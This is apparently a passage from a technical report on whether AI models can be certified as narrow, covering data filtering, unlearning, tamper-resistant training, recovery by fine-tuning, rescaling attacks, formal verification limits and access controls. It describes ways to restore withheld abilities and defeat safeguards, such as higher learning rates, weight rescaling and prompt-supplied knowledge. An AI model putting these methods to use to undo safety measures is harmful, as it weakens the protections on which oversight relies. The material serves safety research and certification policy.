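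The effect grew with scale because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins than filtered ones did as model size increased. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones. The filtered models improved 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%) without seeing any viral proteins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Here, some of an ability that is only a proxy for a dangerous one did emerge from such data.

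The averages also combine very uneven results across virus families. One family accounted for about 78% of the loss in sequence prediction at 3 billion parameters, and it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation ranking had got worse. The unfiltered models had predicted that family best, so filtering could reduce performance most there. A certificate that reported only the average would understate the filtered model's remaining ability on most viruses.

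Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery by fine-tuning the filtered models on the withheld sequences and testing them at intervals. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Recovering sequence prediction at 3 billion parameters took the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. At 34% of an H100's peak speed, that is 12 to 20 hours on one chip, which costs 47 to 79 US dollars at 4 dollars an hour.

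At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the original training run took roughly

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (315 × 10^9) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

Recovery therefore took between 0.25% and 0.4% of the compute used for pretraining. At the same prices, pretraining would cost about 19,000 dollars, the most a perfect filter could add to an attacker's computing bill. The pretraining run also used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to require approval, so someone with the data could train the unfiltered model from scratch without it.

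The compute needed for recovery clearly rose with model size, from at most 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to at least 14 at 3 billion. The evidence that the largest model needed more data is weaker. A 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as a 650-million-parameter one. If both had needed the same number of tokens, the larger would have taken 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the range measured for it. That range is wide because the researchers tested the larger model at only four points during fine-tuning.

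Restoring viral performance in the 650-million-parameter models raised their error on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This increase is much smaller than the viral error that fine-tuning removed, but someone who wanted the full range of abilities might have to mix in some of the original data and train for longer.

Longer pretraining might make filtering look more effective. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when Maiwald and colleagues stopped at 150,000 steps. ESM-2, the published family of models whose design they copied, was trained for 500,000. They also trained only one model per setting and did not account for the effort of finding the data. Ignoring that effort is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public.

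### How far recovery spreads

Someone may be able to restore a withheld ability without the withheld data. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before fine-tuning. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. This training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind. But a narrowness certificate usually sets an absolute threshold t, which a model could exceed after harmless fine-tuning like this.

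Recovery generalizes further to some kinds of withheld data than to others. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded a large class of viruses. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on most of the species in a group of closely related viruses and tested it on a species they had held back. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours of H100 time, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted DNA of a kind in its original training data.

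They then held back a whole group of species and fine-tuned the model on more distant relatives of that group. In one case, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, but it was still higher than for familiar DNA. In another, 2,000 steps produced no significant drop. Similarly, when Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viral families, the damage was mostly confined to those families. An attacker therefore seems to need data fairly close to each missing ability, which makes a broad set of abilities harder to restore than a single one.

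The weights may also contain useful information that doesn't show up in the model's ordinary output. Wei and colleagues looked for it with linear probes, which multiply each of the model's internal features by a number and add up the results. They chose the numbers to fit labelled examples and left the model unchanged. Before fine-tuning, Evo 2's probability scores had a correlation of 0.034 with the measured effects of viral mutations, and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning raised this to 0.164. A probe on the original model reached 0.159 on a slightly different test set, about as good as a protein model trained without a filter.

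These correlations are low, and they are only partly evidence about Evo 2. The best probe on an ordinary language model of similar size, not trained on DNA sequences, reached about two-thirds of that correlation, so much of the signal may come from the labelled examples. Still, Evo 2's features were clearly better than the language model's, and fitting a probe takes far less computation than 29 hours of fine-tuning. A certifier who looked only at Evo 2's own scores would have missed the signal the probe found.

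### Filtering text

Text is harder to filter than protein sequences because a document does not come with a label for every ability it could teach. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology that could serve as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Their filter first searched each document for words from a list. The simpler version removed every document with two or more matches, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

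The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on the proxy questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on technical text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the added safeguards.

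That much fine-tuning takes about 13 exaFLOPs, which is close to the figure for the largest protein model and only 0.06% of the 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP used for pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. Their fine-tuning text came from a research collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and a truly dangerous collection might require rarer expertise. The difficulty of obtaining data would not stop a second attacker who can copy the first one's.

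The filter also did not stop models from using the missing information when it was in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the proxy questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had withheld.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaced them. Token filtering catches a few medical sentences in an article about something else, while a document filter either misses them or removes the whole article.

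With the stricter version, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. That amount of compute would be about 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than two minutes on an H100 at half its peak speed. Filtering whole documents reduced the effective compute by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, though they lost a little ability in biology.

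The factor of 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the strictly filtered one needed only 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model that had learned medicine and then had it removed by unlearning. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned one. A developer who quoted the factor of 7,000 as a measure of security would greatly overstate how hard it is to teach the model medicine.

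Rathi and Radford also found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. The disagreement may come partly from how much pretraining data the models had. Rathi and Radford increased the data in proportion to model size, so their largest model had about 30 times as much as their smallest, whereas the protein models all had the same amount. If every model had needed the same number of tokens to recover, the largest language model's share would have been about a thirtieth of the smallest's, but the protein models' shares would have been equal. For a certificate with a fixed budget, the absolute amount of training needed for recovery is the safer figure to report.

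Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems most durable when it removes an entire area of science or engineering. It has worked less well on toxic language, willingness to obey harmful requests and some very specialised topics, and one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge is easier to withhold because it comes from a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering is poorly suited to withholding general reasoning, which a model could pick up from almost any text.

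### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the ability. In a widely used method called RMU, developers fine-tune the model so that its internal representation of forbidden material moves towards a random vector, while its representation of other material stays the same. The model then does about as well on forbidden questions as random guessing would. In a relearning test, researchers check whether the knowledge is gone by fine-tuning the model on related material and measuring how fast its accuracy returns.

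A withheld ability usually returns very fast. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied a range of published methods to the same 8-billion-parameter language model and attacked each at several learning rates. The test used four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Type | Accuracy before the attack | Slowest learning rate | Ten times that rate |
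|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | Unlearning | 20% | 61% after 120 steps | 62% after 23 steps |
| RMU | Unlearning | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 63% after 30 steps |
| NPO | Unlearning | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | 62% after 40 steps |
| RepNoise | Tamper-resistant | 33% | 47% after 510 steps | 63% after 30 steps |
| TAR | Tamper-resistant | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 64% after 66 steps |

Nobody could teach a model this much biology from nothing in a few dozen steps. The fine-tuning must mostly have restored access to knowledge that was still in the weights. (Some developers avoid the problem by confining risky knowledge during training to parameters that they can later delete.)

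Teaching the radiology assistant not to answer questions on other subjects is a weaker intervention than unlearning. If 30 steps are enough to undo a deliberate attempt to remove abilities, the assistant's general abilities are unlikely to stay withheld for longer.

### Training for resistance to tampering

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in place and is meant to make fine-tuning fail. In TAR, developers simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks make less progress. The table shows that this worked well against an attacker who used a very low learning rate but badly against one who raised it.

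Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explain such methods as ways to slow down optimisation. Where the error curves sharply as the weights change, large training steps overshoot. If L is the largest curvature, the safe step size is about 1/L. For the best method of its kind on a bowl-shaped surface, the number of steps that guarantees success is about

k = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1,

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and ε is the error the attacker will accept. Making L a hundred times larger multiplies k by about ten. This is close to the idea behind the condition number κ that Zheng and colleagues used for linear models.

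Their own method, SpecDef, raises the curvature directly. It stretches some of the weight matrices and inserts layers that cancel the stretching, so the model's answers stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning becomes slow or ineffective. They proved that this slows down someone who isn't trying to defeat it, but that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore the original speed by making the model larger. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. A broad class of methods that slow optimisation has the same limitation.

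SpecDef might still help a certifier who trusts the holder of the weights and worries about accidents, such as a hospital carelessly fine-tuning its model, but it offers little protection against a thief. Fine-tuning also isn't the only threat. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that models with these defenses can output harmful knowledge left in their weights without any fine-tuning.

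### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A successful recovery experiment shows that restoring the ability costs no more than the researchers spent. A certificate needs evidence that it costs no less than some amount. Let R be the true recovery cost:

R = the smallest cost(a), over every modification a in M that restores the ability.

One successful recovery using 24 exaFLOPs proves that R is at most 24 exaFLOPs. To certify the model at budget B, someone has to show that R is greater than B, meaning that every modification within that budget fails, including those nobody has tried.

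In the range of 14 to 24 exaFLOPs for the largest protein model, the lower figure means only that one particular fine-tuning run had not finished by then. It is not a lower bound on the compute needed to restore the withheld ability. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, full fine-tuning on the withheld families, and they say that attacks using less compute plausibly exist.

The language-model table shows that a failed attack can make a model seem much more resistant than it is, because the result depends on the attacker's skill. A certifier who had tried only the slowest learning rate would have reported that TAR held for 510 steps with almost no loss. At ten times that rate, the same model lasted about 66 steps.

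Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found a subtler version of the problem in the *Deep Ignorance* models. Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. Someone can make some weights larger and others smaller so that the changes cancel out and the model's answers stay the same, but fine-tuning may then proceed at a different speed.

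They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps, with three runs for each setting. Accuracy on the training questions reached 58.5% for the filtered model and 68.9% for the unfiltered one, so filtering seemed to make the ability harder to restore. But after a rescaling that required no data or training, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model, which had all the knowledge that the filter was supposed to withhold, slower than the filtered one. It took 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy, up from 125, while the filtered model took 150.

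Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for rescaling. But on new questions, the rescaled filtered model reached 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one, so some of the benefit of filtering may have survived. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original experiment. Still, the comparison shows that the number of steps to recovery depends partly on how the weights are written down, which an attacker can change with almost no effort.

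They define a certificate as a lower bound that holds for every attack in a stated family. If the family includes rescaling, the bound must hold for the fastest version of the weights that an attacker can reach. They also prove that removing information is not enough to guarantee such a bound.

Recovery experiments therefore give much better grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one. The largest filtered protein model recovered with at most a quarter of the compute in the example budget of 10^20 FLOP and 100,000 training examples, so a certificate that limited only compute would be false. But the fine-tuning used about 435,000 sequences, more than four times the permitted number, so the experiment doesn't settle whether 100,000 would be enough. A certifier would have to run it again with less data, and if the model then failed to recover, a better choice of sequences might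 still have worked.

Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make this sufficiently difficult. That is a reasonable aim for a developer who wants to reduce risk. A certifier has the harder job of estimating how much effort it takes, and each better attack can only lower that estimate.

### A missing part and a missing whole

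All of these experiments restore one missing part of a domain in which the model is otherwise capable. The filtered protein models had already trained on at least 95% of the protein collection and learned how proteins in general fit together, and the language models could already process English. Converting a driving model into a general one would instead mean training it on nearly everything.

The protein figures give a rough idea of how much existing knowledge helped recovery. If viral sequences are of average length, the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model saw about 2.8 billion tokens of them during pretraining. Recovery took between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens, or 30% to 50% as many. Knowing about other proteins seems to have reduced the viral training needed by 50% to 70%. Recovery took very few tokens compared with the whole of pretraining mainly because viral proteins were such a small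 part of the pretraining data.

The 0.4% figure therefore doesn't imply that someone could turn a protein model into a general assistant for 0.4% of the cost of training one. The protein model would lack most of a general assistant's knowledge, and earlier experiments with small models suggest that protein training helps little with language. Recovery in Evo 2 also weakened with distance, and ordinary English is much further from proteins than one group of viruses is from another.

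The error could also be in the opposite direction. Knowledge of viral proteins consists of specific facts, and a model may need to see examples of each family to learn them. General reasoning might depend more on skills that a narrow model has already learned from its own task, so restoring it could take less data than the amount of missing text suggests. Recovery experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

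## Tests and proofs about weights, before and after an update

Recovery experiments can try only some of the modifications that a weights certificate covers, but a proof could cover them all. Even with a budget of zero, when nobody changes the weights, running the network on test inputs isn't enough to certify that it is narrow.

### Gaps between test points

Engineers sometimes remove a skill from a network by finding the units that seem to carry it, setting their weights to zero and testing whether the skill is gone. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proved that no finite, deterministic black-box test can certify such a removal. A black-box test uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It is deterministic if the same outputs always lead to the same next input and the same verdict.

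In their counterexample, a network takes numbers as input and has skill A wherever one of its outputs is positive. After the edit, three leftover units still feed that output with

tent(x) = β[r(x − c + w) − 2r(x − c) + r(x − c − w)],

where r replaces negative numbers with zero. The tent is zero up to c − w, rises to βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w and stays there. Any finite set of test points leaves a gap somewhere along the x axis, and a narrow enough tent fits inside it. Lowering the output by βw/2 then makes it negative at every test point but positive within w/2 of c. In one demonstration, the skill appeared to be gone at all 40,401 points of a grid and at 300 random inputs. It survived in a strip 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

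Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help. Suppose a procedure approves a network that lacks the skill. It tried only finitely many inputs, so someone can add a tent that avoids them all. The procedure then gets the same answers and approves the altered network, which has the skill.

Random tests have a similar weakness. If the skill survives on a fraction δ of the inputs, m independent uniform draws all miss it with probability (1 − δ)^m, and the construction can make δ arbitrarily small. When δ is one in a million, 10,000 draws miss the skill 99% of the time. Random draws can still support a weaker claim. If two million of them find nothing, then δ is below 1.5 in a million, with 95% confidence. The proofs don't cover testers who combine random and adaptive choices, or anyone who inspects the weights.

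A region that small would hardly matter if inputs arrived at random, but people who want a forbidden answer search for the prompt that produces it. Such regions can also arise without being designed. Among 160 small trained networks with four or five inputs, Uddin and colleagues found three in which an edit passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random tests, yet the network kept the skill on some untested inputs. They found none among 160 networks with two or three inputs. Nobody knows the rate in networks of practical size.

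### How many examples a certificate needs

A certifier might hope to do better by assuming that the network belongs to a known family of limited size. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) worked out how many examples certification would take under this assumption. Their certificate is a set of inputs, paired with correct answers, that only one function in the family matches.

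If the inputs are strings of n bits, the possible values of any t chosen bits divide the inputs into 2^t blocks. If the family includes, for each block, an impostor that differs from the correct function only inside that block, each example can rule out at most one impostor, so the certificate needs at least 2^t examples. When n and t are both 100, that is about 10^30 examples.

A family needs very little spare capacity to include all these impostors. One extra gate suffices for circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum is large enough. For transformers, one extra attention head and six extra numbers at each position suffice. Some functions need only a modest number of examples within the smaller family but exponentially many within the larger one.

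Allowing a fixed error rate makes the number of examples manageable. But at an error rate of one in a million, a function of 100 bits can still be wrong on about 10^24 inputs.

The impostors in the proof are artificial, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained transformers to recognise correct sums. Of 150 models for 10-bit numbers that had passed large training and validation checks, ten made mistakes on a held-out set of about 3.1 million items, typically five each. No two models failed on the same item, so ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten faulty models. Random sampling would take about 3.01 million items, or 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of catching them all.

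A narrowness certificate can require less than exact correctness. If it limits only a model's average score on a fixed collection of tasks, ordinary sampling can estimate that score well. The exponential bound applies to the stronger claim that no input brings out the ability, which a certifier needs when users choose their own prompts.

### Removal proved for every input

Someone who can read the weights can reason about all inputs at once. Uddin and colleagues converted each weight into an exact fraction and split each unit into two cases, depending on whether its sum is positive. They then had a solver search a given region for any input on which the network still had the skill. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the skill is gone throughout the region.

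This worked for a small transformer with two attention heads and internal vectors of eight numbers. The proof covered every token sequence in the model's input space, along with small disturbances to the embeddings. The edit had to switch off both an attention head and three other units, because the skill survived when only the head or only the units were off. A second skill provably remained, but it tolerated disturbances of only 0.013 after the edit, down from 0.034.

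The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units. In a one-head version of this transformer, a single proof with disturbances took 230 seconds. When the width rose from 8 to 12, the solver exceeded its five-minute limit.

A faster method passes upper and lower bounds through the layers instead of splitting every case. Anything it proves is true, though it can fail to prove some true claims. It certified removal in a standard two-layer transformer of width 64 for disturbances to the embedding of up to 0.0091. Replacing a single token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, more than 300 times as far, so the proof covers noise around particular inputs but not every prompt a user could write.

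Researchers can verify larger networks when the property is simpler. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools from an annual contest. In one kind of problem, the tools check whether a digit classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given image. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

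They also tightened the contest's rules on rounding errors, which can decide whether a borderline counterexample is valid. A certificate based on a proof must therefore specify the number format and the software that runs the network, as well as the weights.

General-purpose provers also face theoretical limits. Suppose a transformer accepts or rejects texts, where accepting stands for showing the forbidden skill, and the certifier wants to know whether it accepts any text at all. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with fixed numerical precision, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that without limits on precision and input length, the problem is undecidable for some types of transformer, meaning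 that no algorithm solves it in every case.

These are worst-case results, and a certifier may refuse any network that the prover cannot verify. That policy is safe, but with current tools it would reject nearly every large language model, including the radiology assistant.

### Whether general ability can be specified

All these proofs also need an exact definition of the skill. Uddin and colleagues experimented with skills such as recognising that a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, or adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by five. They acknowledge that real harmful abilities have no such exact definition. Narrowness is even harder to define because it concerns every ability outside the domain.

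*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that if "general" means able to do anything computable, no feasible system qualifies, and if it means able to do some chosen set of tasks, the definition isn't really general. The top level of the scale in *Defining AI Agents* covers all human cognitive tasks, which is clear enough for discussion but isn't a formal condition that a solver could check.

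Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that generality has no meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a resource budget. A law could specify all of these, much as the definition of narrowness specifies D, t and B. The certificate would then cover only the listed tasks, so it could miss an unlisted ability.

Majumdar also concludes that no computable procedure can certify generality without ever wrongly approving or refusing. This is less of an obstacle to certifying narrowness, because a certifier of narrowness can tolerate wrong refusals. The argument also relies on results about arbitrary programs, whereas a fixed network with a limited input length has only finitely many inputs, which could in principle all be tested. But there are about 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, too many to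 test in practice, and the certifier would still need an exact rule for judging each answer.

A certificate could instead define the absence of an ability as resemblance to a model that never learned it. Checking this usually requires having that model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examines methods that choose among unlearned models without seeing a retrained reference model. It proves that such a method can always choose adequately only if its observations determine how much the reference model has forgotten. The result doesn't rule out methods that inspect the weights or choose their queries adaptively.

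We can avoid defining general ability by specifying exactly what the network does. If a network provably computes the check digit of a card number for every permitted input, it can't also write a computer virus, and the proof doesn't require a definition of "virus".

### Networks built from a specification

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) produced networks like this without training. They gave a language model a plain-language description of a task, and it wrote a short program that set every weight. They proved that 12 of 15 such networks were exact on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12 first needed a correction to a constant that had put every date off by one day.

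The network for the Luhn checksum, which catches mistyped card numbers, is correct on all 10^16 strings of 16 digits. The proof adds one digit at a time and tracks the states that the hidden layer can reach, instead of running every string. There are only 145 such states, so the proof took a tenth of a second.

They then tried 30 new specifications, and the first attempt was provably exact for 25 of them. The other five computed taxes and came within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million.

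The proofs take little work partly because the weights are mostly small integers or short binary fractions. The usual 32-bit number format represents every whole number up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) exactly. If the absolute values of the terms in a sum total no more than that, in units that make every term a whole number, the computer never rounds, whatever order it adds them in. A proof in exact arithmetic then holds for the running program too. Ordinary training produces irregular weights with no planned structure, so a certifier of a trained network can rarely use these shortcuts.

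Testing would have been a poor substitute even for networks this simple. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights to create 567 faulty versions, and 20,000 random inputs failed to expose 42 of them.

A certified network can fail without warning outside its stated domain. The shortest-path network is correct for distances up to 4,096 but returns 4,096 for anything longer. With 16-bit arithmetic, it makes a mistake at the first step.

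The method's main limitation is the choice of tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified networks only for tasks with a precise mathematical specification, and none of the networks was a transformer. They also note that when a rule is used on its own, an ordinary program is simpler. Hospitals want neural networks to read X-rays because nobody can write down the rule for reading them.

Exactness doesn't stop anyone from retraining the file either, but the Luhn network would probably stay narrow anyway because of its size. Its 31,298 weights take up about 125 kilobytes at 32 bits each, which leaves little room for anything else.

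### Same function, different update

A large network has room for much more, so its certificate has to cover what further training might do. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that a network's behaviour before an update can't show what the update will do, even to a tester who checks every possible input, because two networks can compute the same function and respond differently to the same training step. For the same reason, rescaling changed how fast the filtered models recovered in the experiments by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues.

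A network with two weights shows how this happens. Let f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, and train it for one step on the input x = 1 with target 0. The loss is L = ½(w₂w₁)² and the step size is 0.01. If the network starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, its output is 1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight:

∂L/∂w₁ = f(1)·w₂ and ∂L/∂w₂ = f(1)·w₁.

Both gradients equal 1, so both weights fall to 0.99, and the new output is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98.

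If the weights instead start at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, their product is still 1, so the two networks give the same output for every x. But the gradient for w₂ is now 10, so the step reduces w₂ by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which takes both w₂ and the new output to 0.

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | 9.999, 0 | 0 |
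| 20, 0.05 | 1 | 19.9995, −0.15 | −3.00 |

In the last row, the step overshoots and leaves the network further from its target than before. For any starting weights with w₁w₂ = 1, the output after the step is

1 − 0.01(w₁² + w₂²) + 0.0001.

Before the update, a tester can observe only the product w₁w₂, but the result depends on the sum of the squares.

The theorem is stronger than this example, in which the new output can't exceed 0.9801 because w₁w₂ = 1 makes the sum of squares at least 2. The theorem concerns a pair of linear layers with at least two inputs and two hidden units, and these layers can be the end of a larger network. Under mild conditions, for any given training data, input and output value, some set of weights computes the original function before one training step on that data and gives the chosen value at the chosen input afterwards. One condition is that the network makes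 some error on the training data, since otherwise the step would change nothing. The proof uses squared loss, though Bakman and colleagues say it extends to many other loss functions.

Any black-box procedure must produce the same result for two such networks, even if one stays within the certificate's limits after the step and the other doesn't. More testing of the unmodified networks can't help, because they behave identically. The theorem proves only that such weights exist. Bakman and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces them.

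The underlying fact, which *Neural Teleportation* (2020) had demonstrated, also has harmless uses. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) describes speeding up training by jumping to weights with the same error but a steeper gradient. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) extends this to other standard training methods.

Anyone who has the weights, the training data and the update rule can calculate the result of an update, as the table does. The model's behaviour alone isn't enough to predict it. Certification is difficult because a stranger with a copy of the weights chooses both the data and the rule.

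### Changes that don't use gradients

A certifier who simplified the problem by considering only gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, would miss other ways to change weights. In *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs that examine a trained network and change its weights directly, without gradient steps.

One small transformer had learned to carry out combinations of commands such as "walk" and "look", but had seen "jump" only on its own. It failed on every new combination that included "jump". The program moved the internal encoding of "jump" to the average of the encodings for "walk", "look" and "run", and added a matching output. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on those combinations to 99.8%. Gradient training on examples generated from the full grammar changed 152,718 weights and reached 99.6%.

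Another test used a network that could walk to a named object but had never picked one up. A program given eight demonstrations raised the network's success rate at picking up objects from 0% to 98.4%. Gradient training on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% when the network had to keep its old skill.

Both networks were small and already had most of what the new skill required. But a certifier who had tried only gradient training with eight demonstrations would have concluded that eight were too few to teach picking up objects.

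### Proofs for a range of weights

A guarantee could instead cover every set of weights within some range, whatever data or algorithm produced them. In the two-weight network, if w₁ and w₂ both stay between 0.9 and 1.1, the output at x = 1 must lie between 0.81 and 1.21. The weights 10 and 0.1 are outside the range, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, even though they compute the same function as 1 and 1.

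*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this for larger networks. The method searches for a large box around the current weights, with a lower and upper limit for each weight, such that a stated property holds everywhere inside. If an update would take a weight outside its limits, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Calculating the bounds for a given box takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, where the property to preserve is the choice of safe actions.

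In experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the property was usually accuracy on an earlier task, which the network was supposed to keep while learning another. They obtained useful guarantees for a small digit classifier. For a larger image network, later training changed only the final layer. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and to offset this, the method may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

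For a narrowness certificate, the property would be an upper limit on ability outside the domain, which again raises the problem of specifying that ability. The starting weights lie inside the box, so they would already have to satisfy the limit. The radiology assistant's weights may not, since an unusual prompt might still bring out its general knowledge.

A box also differs from a modification budget because it limits how far the weights may move, not how much computation goes into changing them. Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten takes almost no computation but may move the weights outside the box. The guarantee therefore holds for an operator who checks every update against the limits, but someone who steals a copy of the file has no reason to check.

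## The deployed system and its access controls

A guarantee for a box of weights depends on the operator to check the updates. A certificate for a deployed system makes that dependence explicit. It has to cover who holds the weight file and how they guard it, as well as the software and the access rules.

The radiology assistant is unlikely to qualify for any certificate except one for the deployed system, because a few dozen steps of fine-tuning would probably restore its general abilities. The hospital might still be able to run it as a service that no user can use for anything but radiology.

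### Which changes each control removes

The definition of narrowness for a weights file lets the same person make every change in M. In a working service, a patient, a hospital engineer and a thief can each do different things. Let r stand for one of these roles, M_r for the changes open to a person in that role, and B_r for the most that person can spend. A system s is then narrow if

P(m(s), k) ≤ t for every role r that the certificate covers, every m in M_r with cost(m) ≤ B_r, and every task k outside D.

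P now measures the best result a person can get with their access, including by choosing prompts carefully. A control helps by removing changes from M_r or by increasing the resources they require.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only access | Users reading or editing the weights, adding layers or feeding in soft prompts | Any ordinary prompt |
| No fine-tuning service | Users training the model on their own examples | Fine-tuning by the operator |
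| Fixed tool list | The operator adding search, memory or other models | Users running such software on their own computers |
| Encrypted weights | The owner of the machine, such as a cloud company, copying the file | Copying by whoever has the keys |
| Hardware attestation | Undetected replacement of the approved file | Use of another copy elsewhere |

Output-only access and a ban on fine-tuning are separate controls because some companies sell fine-tuning through their interfaces, which lets customers change the model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

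With both controls in place, users can choose inputs but can't change the weights. The certifier then has to establish that the assistant is narrow on every possible input. This is still hard, but the certifier no longer has to consider what users could do by retraining, rescaling or adding layers.

The interface can sometimes limit how much information a user can extract, whatever the weights contain. Suppose the service returns only one of 20 X-ray findings and allows each account 1,000 requests a day. Each reply carries at most 4.3 bits, so a user can extract no more than about 540 bytes a day. Extracting a one-megabyte manual would take about five years. For this limit to hold, the operator would have to stop people from opening many accounts. The same request limit would restrict a chatbot far less, since 1,000 replies of 500 tokens could carry nearly a megabyte.

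A fixed tool list restricts the operator more than the users. It stops the hospital from attaching a search engine, but a user can still paste a passage into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. A user can also run an agent loop and store its memory on their own computer, sending the service one prompt at a time.

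*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 controls on AI services, notes that fine-tuning can remove a refusal that developers have trained into the weights. Controls outside the weights, such as a separate filter, a request limit or the power to suspend an account, can survive fine-tuning unless the person doing it also controls the platform.

### Bounding answers outside the domain

For a service that replies in text, the nearest thing to a proof is domain certification, which Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, developed for uses such as a health chatbot. They define a set F of forbidden answers, which lie outside the intended domain and could do some harm. Nonsense can stay out of F. A language model L gives each answer y a probability L(y|x), which depends on the prompt x. An "atomic certificate" for a single answer is a number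 ε_y such that

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y, for every prompt x.
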